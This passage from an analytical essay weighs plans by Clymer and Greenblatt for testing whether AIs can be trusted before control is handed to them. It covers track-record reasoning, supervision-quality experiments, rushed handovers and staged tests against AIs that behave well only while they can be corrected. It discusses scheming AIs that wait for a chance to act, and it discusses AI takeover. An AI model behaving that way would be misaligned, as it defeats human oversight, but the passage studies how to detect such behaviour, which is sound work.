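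Clymer's answer is good for questions that resemble the training questions. Graders with no opinion about student loans can still recognize careful work on them, and later events will show whether the forecasts were right. The answer is weaker for the licence because, as with Shulman's plan, success on checkable questions may not carry over to moral ones. Clymer would probably reply that he promises only better conclusions than people would reach on their own. That may be enough when people have to decide anyway, but the assembly can refuse.

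A critic in the comments thinks even honest AIs would stray from the task over such a long time, much as a lawyer might decide to become a monk. Clymer replies that societies tend to correct themselves, for example by creating agencies to deal with corrupt companies. But societies have made these corrections after mistakes they could survive, and the assembly is worried about a mistake that nobody could undo.

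### What a good record on small tasks shows

The step-by-step plan treats success at each stage as a reason to move to the next. The strength of that reason depends on what people were unsure about.

Before a trial, the members might give a 60% chance that their AI is reliable, a 30% chance that it is careless and fails one task in a hundred, and a 10% chance that it behaves well only while people can correct it. If the AI then completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the members can rule out the careless kind, which would almost never manage that. The chance that their AI is reliable rises to 86%, but the chance that it behaves well only while people can correct it also rises, to 14%. Another 100,000 successes would not change either figure, because both kinds of AI would produce the same record.

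An honest AI can still disappoint people at the next stage. A commenter on Clymer's ideas gives the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and mismanages it. The musician's kindness was real, but the new job required skills that the old one had not tested.

Greenblatt acknowledges that people need to predict how AIs will behave in situations they "can't afford to run even once". One of his ideas is to vary the quality of supervision. Staff could train four versions of an AI with graders who spend an hour, a day, a week or a month on each task, then compare the versions on a few very hard tasks that they can check at great expense. If all four report honestly about 97% of the time, the quality of supervision seems to make little difference, and the honesty may well extend to tasks that nobody can check. If the rate rises with grading time, from 70% to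 80%, 88% and 93%, the honesty depends on the checking, and people should expect less of it where they cannot check.

Long trials are also possible. If AIs will work unsupervised for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. Reviewing that work is the hard part, because although experiments may be quick to check, four years of philosophy could take people years to read and understand. Greenblatt assumes throughout that people have ruled out scheming by some other means. He designed his tests for AIs like the musician, and they would not catch an AI that was waiting for its chance.

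### When there is no time for small steps

All this takes time, and Greenblatt mostly writes about developers who have very little. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarizes a plan he co-wrote for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company keeps making its AIs more capable until they are just capable enough to take over managing AI development. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hands that management over to them while some of the lead remains.

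One reason to hand over early, to the weakest AIs that can do the job, is that more capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to check. Another is that the job doesn't need their extra speed. An AI as good as the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast. If a job would take people 20 months, AIs working at 20 times human speed would finish it in one month, and AIs at 500 times human speed would finish it in about a day. The faster AIs would save less than a month, which is little compared with the several months people may need to prepare any handover.

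Keeping people in charge of every decision has a drawback too. If the AIs have to wait for people to understand each result before moving on, the work slows to human speed, and a reckless rival may finish first.

However, a deadline limits the time for testing. Ten steps with six weeks of testing each would take 60 weeks. A company with a six-month lead could complete four of them, or all ten with about two and a half weeks of testing each. It would be most likely to drop the slow tests, such as asking people to read years of philosophical work.

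The *Distillation* acknowledges that an AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the roadmap's plan, which is only a recommendation for making the best of too little time. Greenblatt would much prefer to have more time, and says that with very little left, it might make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. That choice can be reasonable if every alternative is worse, but it does not express trust in the sense of justified confidence. So if a company hands over control in a hurry, the assembly should not take the decision as evidence that the AIs deserved trust.

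An early handover might not be permanent. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that AIs might hand power back because they had finished a limited task, could not make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability, or discovered that their values were wrong and honestly admitted it. It concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in working order. That would help after a handover on Earth, but not after the licence.

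### What each step would have to show

The assembly can set its own tests because it is not racing a rival company. It might put the following steps between the present tool and the licence.

| What people rely on the AI for | What they should see before going further |
|---|---|
| Answers that they check one by one | It makes few errors on planted cases, including kinds of error that its builders did not expect |
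| Work that they check only in part | It works equally well when it has reason to think nobody will look |
| Helping to build the next generation | Each generation does better on sealed tests, reports faults that people had missed, and stays honest under weaker supervision |
| Nearly all work, while people keep the long-run decisions | It has let people stop and change it when a lot was at stake, and its drift from the original answers has levelled off |
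| Governing a settlement that people can still take back | Several generations of settlers have governed well, including when their interests conflicted with human ones |

The evidence at each step has to come from sources other than the AI that would gain from passing. Earlier tools, rival systems and human investigators could all supply some. Staff should respond to a failure by going back a step, not by training the AI on the test until it passes.

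No row of the table covers the licence, because every trial takes place while people can still intervene. The assembly could leave a settlement alone for ten years, but settlers who knew that humans might return would still have a reason to behave. To go further, the members would need to understand how AIs' values form and change. They could test a theory of this at the earlier steps by using it to predict how far the next generation's values would drift, and in which direction, before anyone looked. If the predictions were right over many generations, including some with new training methods, the members would have a reason to believe the theory's predictions about settlers whom nobody could correct.
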